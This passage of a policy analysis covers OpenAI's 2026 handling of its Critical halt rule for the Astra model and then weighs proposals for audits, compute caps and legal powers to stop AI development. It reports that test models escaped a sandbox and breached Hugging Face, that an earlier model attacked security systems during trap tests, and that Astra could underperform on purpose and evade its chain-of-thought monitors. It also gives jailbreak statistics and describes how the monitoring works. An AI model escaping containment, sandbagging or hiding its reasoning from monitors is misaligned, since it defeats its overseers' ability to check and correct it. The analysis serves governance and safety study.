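Even so, neither critic wanted Anthropic to keep the old rule for its own sake. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought dropping it was right, although he wanted people to hold the company responsible for having made the promise. He would prefer Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because a badly designed document required it. Mowshowitz thought it more honest to abandon the commitment openly than to break it quietly at the next release. Their complaint applies equally to a hard stop that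 a company writes for itself, since the company could rewrite that too.

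## OpenAI's Astra model: a conditional halt in practice, 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its own halt rule for the first time. Its Preparedness Framework called for halting development when a model reached the "Critical" level, and its model Astra seemed to have reached it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first saying so publicly.

### What the framework required

OpenAI's April 2025 version was in force. Under it, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too, even if the company never plans to release it.

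A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (security holes the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's rule was to "halt further development" once a model reached this level, until the company had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

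OpenAI can satisfy that clause by specifying a standard, even if it hasn't finished building anything. The main text is stricter, because it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development. By severe harm OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no number for how small the remaining risk must be.

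OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published the rule. Its examples of suitable safeguards cover only the High level, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized that version because the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard while its best model was on hold until the standard was finished.

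### From the July incident to the September release

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI's production safeguards were off during the test, and the company believes they would have prevented the breach.

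OpenAI then stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen its research environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes this pause to the Hugging Face incident, not to the Critical rule. In the first week of August, OpenAI staff were already telling a security conference that the company was slowing its research to improve security.

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the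 company voluntarily told the White House about the delay, while the administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. It also described a new monitoring system, in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

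OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's work took about 20% as much computing power as the work itself.

The large training run restarted on 28 August, though OpenAI kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September the company declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It began releasing the model to a limited group of organisations on 3 September. Business customers and subscribers to its $100 and $200 monthly plans began getting it the next day, as Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

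According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version of Astra refuses advanced security work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. At first, OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for this work, and it planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

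### Did OpenAI halt development?

In August, OpenAI paused the parts of its work on Astra that fell short of its new controls and continued with the rest. Axios observed at the time that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

OpenAI could argue that the halt clause never applied, because it did not rate Astra Critical until 1 September and by then considered the safeguards adequate. The framework partly supports this. For a model that OpenAI only expects to reach the Critical level, it calls for additional safeguards during development and does not mention a halt.

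On that reading, however, OpenAI would never have to halt anything. It could leave a model at "cannot rule out" until the safeguards were ready, then announce the rating and the safeguards together. OpenAI did announce Astra's rating and safeguards together, four days after the large training run restarted. The timing has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI spent those weeks gathering evidence about both the model and its protections.

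OpenAI was more cautious about a threshold that did not require a halt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats Astra as High for biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, although further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. If OpenAI had handled the hacking threshold the same way, Astra would have counted as Critical from 7 August.

OpenAI's standard for safeguards was probably unfinished while some of the work on Astra went ahead. A second defence is that OpenAI had already specified its safeguards by then, since it listed new controls in the same announcement. But on 18 August it was still describing security requirements that it had defined and started to put in place over the weeks since the incident, and it did not explain publicly what safeguards a Critical model needed until 1 September.

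OpenAI therefore seems to have stayed within the wording of its framework, but only because the wording was loose. Anyone who took "halt further development" literally would have expected the company to stop all work on Astra for at least a few days.

A complete halt would not necessarily have been safer, because it would have delayed OpenAI's safety and alignment work, which the company moved into the new, more secure environments first. Smaller training runs also gave OpenAI evidence about how the model behaved before it restarted the largest one. The strongest argument for a full stop is that it is easy to check, whereas outsiders could not tell which workloads OpenAI had paused or whether the others met the controls.

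### Did OpenAI avoid the trigger?

OpenAI ran the tests, announced an unclear result the day after reaching it, and later confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, although critics of stop rules predict that a developer will avoid a result that could halt its work.

OpenAI also kept testing Astra after the easy tests stopped being informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5% (Willison 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. While taking this test, Astra found and used two zero-day flaws that were not part of it.

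Human experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox when the browser opened a web file, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. A company that wanted a low rating could have blamed the perfect benchmark score on contaminated data and skipped these tests.

Disclosure probably cost OpenAI less than the theory assumes. After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders were already watching for dangerous hacking ability in its models, and a low rating for Astra would have been hard to defend. A high rating can also attract customers, since a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to anyone who has to fix them. On the day of the release the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome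 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals human abilities.)

OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for biological and chemical weapons, which would have called for a separate halt. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four tests OpenAI used to assess this, three of which were new.

| Test | Astra's best score | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
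| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a virus and its bacterial host evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

None of these results is close enough to its cutoff to suggest that OpenAI adjusted the cutoff to get a pass. But OpenAI chose the cutoffs itself, and it called those for the three new tests preliminary and based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also found that Astra, when told to underperform in a test, could do so without its monitors detecting it. No evidence suggests that Astra did this on the biology tests, but the finding makes any low score from such a model less reassuring.

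### Who judged the safeguards?

OpenAI decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. Its leadership makes the final decision, appoints the members of the internal group that reviews safeguards, and can act without that group's advice. The board can reverse leadership's decisions and one of its committees can review them, but the framework does not require approval from anyone outside the company. OpenAI's August plan gave government agencies and safety organisations a role in testing Astra's capabilities, but no veto over its release.

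The company published some of its evidence. It identified two dangers: criminals might use Astra for attacks, and Astra might take harmful actions nobody had authorised.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage, because the fixed sets of jailbreak prompts come from attacker programs aimed at OpenAI's older models.

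Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. With GPT-5.6 Sol, that chance would be more than 99%. OpenAI therefore also runs separate filters on conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It expected these measures to hinder legitimate users more at launch than it ultimately wanted.

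OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they tried to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI revised its system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to add that the absence of observed failures did not establish reliability in other settings. Even 100 tests without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

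OpenAI's case relies partly on reading Astra's chain of thought to catch bad behaviour, but the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes do so without OpenAI's internal monitors catching it.

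OpenAI responded that Astra usually evaded its monitors only when testers instructed it to, that it broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that monitoring was only a second line of defence. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on tests of good behaviour that a model may recognise as tests. Fried reported that OpenAI called the decline serious, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring. An independent judge could have accepted all of OpenAI's evidence and still wanted the monitoring fixed before release.

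### Changing the rule while it applied

On 18 August, while its largest planned training run was on hold, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. Axios reported that most of the framework's text dated from 2023.

OpenAI did not lower the threshold to get Astra through. The definition of Critical that it applied on 1 September matched the April 2025 text in substance. Most of the changes it described in August were additions, such as monitoring more kinds of work and requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It also required new models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them widely. The timing still looks bad, as it did when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025 just before the standard took effect.

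OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the rewrite was more late than opportunistic. If the company had finished it on time, outsiders could have compared Astra's safeguards with a standard written before anyone knew what Astra could do. Instead, OpenAI wrote the standard and judged its own compliance in the same few weeks.

### Did rivals gain ground?

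Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week OpenAI released Astra. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a broad index of model ability, which gives a rough measure of how the leaders' positions changed. The figures for 3 September come from Willison's post.

| Date | OpenAI's best public model | Anthropic's best public model | Anthropic's lead |
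|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 1 point |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 5 points |
| 9 September | GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Claude Fable 5.1, 53 | None |

The scores for 9 September are on a different scale. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 61 to 47 in six days, so Artificial Analysis must have changed the index in between. Based on the first two rows, OpenAI seems to have lost ground over the summer, but it is level with Anthropic in the last one.

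Meta made the largest gain. Its best model scored 51 in July, eight points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September its newly released Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of Astra, but Astra was ahead again on the revised index.

If the same two models can be five points apart one week and level the next, the index can't reliably measure what OpenAI lost from a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI also never published its planned release date for Astra. An earlier release might have given it a few weeks alone in first place, because GPT-5.6 Sol was six points behind Fable 5.1 on the revised index.

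The delay did no obvious commercial damage. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 at a cost of $3.26 per task, against $7.63. Even with the pauses, OpenAI released a new flagship model within about eight weeks of GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out around 9 July.

OpenAI's pause is a weak test of the claim that whoever stops alone falls behind. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed in September that it too had paused some training, and OpenAI never stopped completely. The hold on the largest training run lasted at least ten days and affected future versions of Astra, so any setback would show up in later models, where outsiders would struggle to separate it from other influences on quality.

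### What made the halt affordable

OpenAI could conclude that Astra was dangerous without giving up the product, because it had a good idea of how to make it safe enough to sell. It had strengthened its defences against hacking with each release since February, when it first rated a model High in that category. The new monitoring was expensive, but a 20% overhead is far from enough to make a model unprofitable. The main delay, from the August announcement to the release, was 27 days, shorter than the six weeks Anthropic announced in November.

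OpenAI also had a lot to lose by abandoning Astra. It had trained the model in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, and charged 2.5 times as much per token for it as for GPT-5.6 Sol. As in the worked example, safeguards cost much less than the model was worth, which gives a company good reason to test.

Under a true hard stop, a Critical rating would have barred OpenAI from ever releasing Astra, so announcing on 7 August that it could not rule one out would have put the whole model at risk. Astra's history is therefore good evidence that a developer will report a trigger when it expects to continue, but almost no evidence of what a developer would do if reporting meant giving up the model.

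The rule's effect is also hard to isolate. OpenAI had begun slowing its research because of the Hugging Face breach, before it reached any conclusion about Astra, though it said the new measures were part of a broader tightening and not only a reaction to the breach. The company might have done less under the same rule if the breach hadn't happened. It might also have tightened its security without the rule, but it would have had less reason to announce that Astra might be Critical.

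Very little work seems to have moved elsewhere. Ordinary customers had little reason to leave because they could keep using GPT-5.6 Sol while they waited. Security professionals, whom OpenAI wanted to help, were the most likely to look for another model, because the limits on Astra would, as OpenAI acknowledged, block some legitimate work to find and fix flaws.

The next halt under the clause could be much harder to accept. The clause also applies to AI that improves itself, a category in which Astra did not reach even the High level. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical in that category is a model that makes several months of research run five times as fast as in 2024, so that a full generation of improvement takes about four weeks instead of twenty. A delay as long as Astra's would then set a company back nearly a whole generation, compared with about a fifth of one at the 2024 pace,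 and the company would have to decide how long to wait while a rival with a similar model kept going.

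## Rules designed to remove the incentives

OpenAI tested Astra, judged its own safeguards and wrote the standard those safeguards had to meet. Many of the rules companies and lawmakers have proposed since June 2026 would assign at least one of those jobs to someone else. A few would rely less on tests of the model and instead limit something easier to count, such as the computing power a company uses for research.

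### Outside testing

Mandatory testing addresses a developer's incentive to avoid learning what its model can do. A government agency, or a firm it licenses, runs the dangerous-capability evaluations, so the developer can't skip them or choose weak ones. The penalty for releasing an untested model still has to exceed what the developer would save by avoiding the test, as the fine did in the worked example.

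Illinois was the first US state to require regular outside checks. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Their agreement is part of a nonbinding accord with the White House, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

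An annual audit is a weaker check than a test before each release. Leading developers now release several models a year, so an auditor may examine a model that has already been on sale for months.

The companies in the accord will also hire their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Anthropic proposed a remedy in its June 2026 framework for federal law, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Each developer would need an evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

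Evidence from pollution control supports assigning auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions, and auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team recheck some of the readings. Those auditors passed far fewer factories that were over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI evaluation is harder to recheck than an emissions reading, because a second tester with better elicitation might get a different result even if both testers were honest. Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified testers, which does not yet exist for AI.

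Mandatory testing can also fail if the tester has no power. Under the federal rules that OpenAI proposed in June, the evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the test ran late, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that expects a bad result would gain by being slow to hand over the model. Making every release wait for a finished test removes that incentive, but an understaffed agency could delay a safe product for months.

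### Evaluators inside the company

A tester who sees a model only in the last days before release can't tell whether the company ignored a worrying result months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had started work.

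Amodei cites bank regulation as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that those supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them. Karpf also notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock market listing despite his concern about AI.

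Even with penalties, people who work beside the staff they supervise can become reluctant to challenge them. In 2014, Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner who had worked inside Goldman Sachs, made public secret recordings that she said showed colleagues avoiding confrontation with the bank. The New York Fed rejected the charge. AI evaluators may have a stronger incentive to be lenient, because the companies they examine are also the most attractive employers in their field. A regulator could rotate evaluators between companies, but each newcomer would need time to learn the systems.

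A company could also move sensitive work beyond the evaluators' reach, for example to a contractor. Evaluators with the same access as employees would miss the large amount of information that big companies withhold from their own staff.

### Protection for people who report

There will never be many embedded evaluators, but a frontier developer has thousands of employees, and some of them will know if it has hidden a result. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and Anthropic's June framework would too. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from the same month, drew on several bipartisan bills, including one on whistleblower protection, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

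Protection from dismissal may not be enough, because an employee who owns shares may lose money by revealing a dangerous result. Anthropic had made its stock market debut less than two weeks before Amodei's November essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). US securities law offsets whistleblowers' losses by paying them 10% to 30% of what the government collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same share of SB 53's largest fine would be at most $300,000.

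A company can also respond by sharing its risk findings with fewer people. In July, Anthropic ended all cleared employees' access to its full risk reports. It had ordinary reasons, but the change left fewer people able to notice a misleading report.

Companies too need some protection if they are to report on themselves. The White House has relied on threats so far. Its AI task force told laboratories in October to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

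American aviation has used leniency to encourage reporting since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain, but the warning went only to other United pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and strips out their names. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine her or suspend her licence. The exceptions include deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, and pilots with another violation in the past five years.

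NASA has received about two million reports, so people do report when they have little to lose. We cannot infer from that total how many accidents the system has prevented, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

A similar scheme would suit incidents such as a model escaping from its test environment, where the company mostly fears embarrassment and fines. It would do much less to encourage developers to report a test result that triggers a hard stop, because a developer would lose its model even if the fine were waived, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake keeps flying.

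### Rules that bind every developer

A national law helps a company that fears losing its customers and its lead if it stops, because the company knows that its domestic rivals face the same rule. Better tests and reports don't address that fear.

A developer's best way to avoid such a law may be to stay outside its scope. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company that gives its model weights away and earns little from them could stay below that figure however capable its models became. A limit based on capability would cover such a company, but would bring back the problem of measuring capability.

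A national law does not bind foreign rivals, but a domestic slowdown might slow them too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American ones and could steal American methods. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. This is a reason to expect less displacement than a simple comparison of the two countries' models suggests, though nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on copying. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei would also back three bills aimed at restraining China.

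An agreement between countries would go further, but each would have to check that the others were complying. Training runs are harder to detect than missile silos, and the same data centres and chips can do ordinary AI work or train a frontier model, as EM360Tech points out. The strictest limits are the easiest to verify. If a treaty required the chips to be switched off, inspectors would only have to confirm that they were idle. If it allowed only some research, inspectors would need to know what each chip was doing, and governments may not want foreigners to see that.

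### Could competitors agree to pause?

Companies that agree with each other to pause may break competition law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its motive.

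Safety has failed as an antitrust defence before. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

The law allows competitors to lobby together, however, so AI companies can jointly ask Congress to order a pause that they could not lawfully arrange themselves. A legal order would also bind a rival that wanted to catch up. But it could let the leading companies support rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or slow their own releases to keep prices high, and describe both as caution.

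*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a limited pause that a company could begin without an agreement with its rivals, and that would reduce how much of its lead it loses. The company would stop training frontier models, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody else paused. Irving is responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses. Irving doubts that companies would more readily promise to pause if their rivals do than pause alone, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions.

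Even a company that paused alone might raise a legal question if it announced conditions for its rivals. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had set out, on a call with investors, the terms on which the company would end a price war, and the commission treated this as an invitation to collude. An offer to stay paused only if others pause looks similar, although regulators might treat AI safety differently from pricing.

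### Limits that do not depend on a test result

Under every remedy so far, a developer still has a reason to fear a positive test. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, would instead limit the inputs to AI research. This limit applies whatever the tests find, so a positive result brings no further restrictions under the rule. In the worked example, a company under this limit would behave like the one with no stop rule, so a regulator would still need another rule to make it test when safeguards are expensive.

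The most detailed proposal is a cap on research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work, publish a breakdown about every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it. In its illustration, a company reduces capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute and increases serving customers from 19% to 51%. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress caused by AI improving AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a disaster, and would use it to put something more durable in place.

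No developer has adopted a cap, and the proposal lists ways to cheat one. Dean and Larsen worry most that developers could use outside compute that never appears in the log or label capabilities research as something else. They believe strong auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive the auditor. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

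A cap on the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research has another weakness, because the company's total compute can grow. Suppose the company above cuts that share from 66% to 15% and then triples its stock of chips. Its capabilities research would use 45% of its original total compute (0.15 × 3), about two thirds of what it used before the cap. A cap on the absolute amount of compute avoids this, though better algorithms would still let the company do more research with the same compute each year.

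A waiting period limits which models a company can use in research. Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and letting an agency lengthen the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company may extend it.

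The AI Futures Project has modelled both versions. According to Lifland, a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait maintained throughout the takeoff would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The later milestone is probably delayed more because holding back each model also slows work on its successor. These are one group's estimates with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longer wait assume that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

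That assumption matters because Amodei's version covers only significant improvements, and a company could take smaller steps. Suppose the wait applies to any model at least 10% better than the one before. Five updates of 9% each would make the last model 54% better than the starting point without triggering a wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait. It would also have to monitor compute because, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could do the forbidden research on any compute that nobody monitors.

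A rule could also set a minimum share of compute for safety work. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so they would be reluctant to use it to develop valuable new training methods that rivals could read. Auditors would therefore not have to decide which projects were really about safety.

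Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. In his economic model, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, taking the compute from customers lowers that chance to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

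If Gan is right, a company could become much safer without delaying its next model, which would address much of the worry about lost leads. His result depends on how much he assumes safety research reduces risk, and nobody knows the true figure. Customers who got worse service might also switch to a rival unless the rule covered that rival too.

### Is it better to judge each model?

The AI Futures Project prefers these limits to a rule based on safety cases. Under a safety-case rule, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and must halt development if the auditors are not convinced. Because the auditors are independent, this conditional rule answers the complaint that developers judge their own models.

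In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks this approach would still fail. Nobody yet knows how to show, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and he expects companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". He also worries about favouritism, because auditors would have no clear standard for treating two companies alike.

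His other main objection is that, even if the auditors were always right, blocking dangerous releases would not stop thieves from stealing a training method before the company has built a dangerous model with it. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The approach would also discourage companies from releasing models or running them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as hacking tests. He would prefer to act now, for example by banning the use of models less than six months old in AI research, or by capping spending on research compute at 10% of its level at the end of 2026.

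In August, Lifland and colleagues described a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors, as their best guess at the ideal system. Suppose a company could switch to a safer algorithm that was ten times less efficient. A risk limit would give it a reason to switch, while a compute cap would discourage the change because the safer algorithm would use up its allowance. A risk limit would also let a company with strong evidence of safety continue development and use better models for safety research.

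They admit that this system would take longer to prepare, be hard to run well, and be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. They suggest starting with simple limits and moving towards the more complex system. So they disagree with Westover less about which system to adopt eventually than about what regulators can manage today, and his evidence on the latter is stronger.

Astra's release supports both sides. OpenAI ran harder hacking tests than it had to, even though a positive result could have halted its work, so safety-based rules do not always discourage such tests. But it also accepted monitoring that its chief scientist said needed strengthening, which is the kind of judgement Westover expects under commercial pressure.

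Compute caps involve judgement too, since no experiment can show that 10% is the right figure. But legislators would have to argue about the figure only occasionally, and auditors could then check compliance by counting compute, whereas safety cases have to be argued over for each new model.

### Who can order a stop?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that the three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of them lets the state block a dangerous model. The AI Act gives the European Commission that power within the EU market.

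*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress that would create a similar power in the United States.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Outside check | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | None required | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | None required | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Annual audits from 2028 | Nobody |
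| EU AI Act | Powers in force since August 2026 | Commission can test models | European Commission, in the EU only |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verifiers | New Commerce Department regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verifiers | New Commerce Department regulator, which must approve releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary |
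| Amodei's five principles | Outline | Agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Government |

MONITOR gives a reluctant company the strongest incentive to test. The company can't sell an advanced model without approval, so it earns nothing by skipping the test. In the worked example, this is enough to make it test even under a hard stop. But the licence requirement applies only to release, so it doesn't cover a company that keeps a model in-house and uses it to build the next one. SAFE AI also requires tests before internal use, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training.

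SAFE AI is also the only one of the three bills that allows limits on research itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. It could also require human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator could block a model without a fixed rule for when to do so. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original bill in July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Obernolte is not formally backing the revised version.

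Anthropic's position on stopping models has shifted. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block both releases and internal training, through a defined process that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland still expects disputes over these decisions because risk assessment is poor, but he prefers that to letting companies weigh their own risks.

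The US government can already stop a model in practice, as it showed in June when it ordered Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable 5 offline. According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR would largely put into law the approval that the Trump administration now expects. Legislation would give companies a known procedure and make a stop less dependent on who is president.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks liability alone isn't enough because the incentives don't align. SAFE AI would go further and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In the worked example, this would increase the developer's loss from a missed danger and so make a good test more valuable.

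None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but the June draft behind FRONTIER might have overridden all three state laws on frontier developers. SAFE AI has the most complete set of powers and one Republican supporter. Its emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) estimates that algorithms become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would be about 15 times as efficient as they are today when those measures start.
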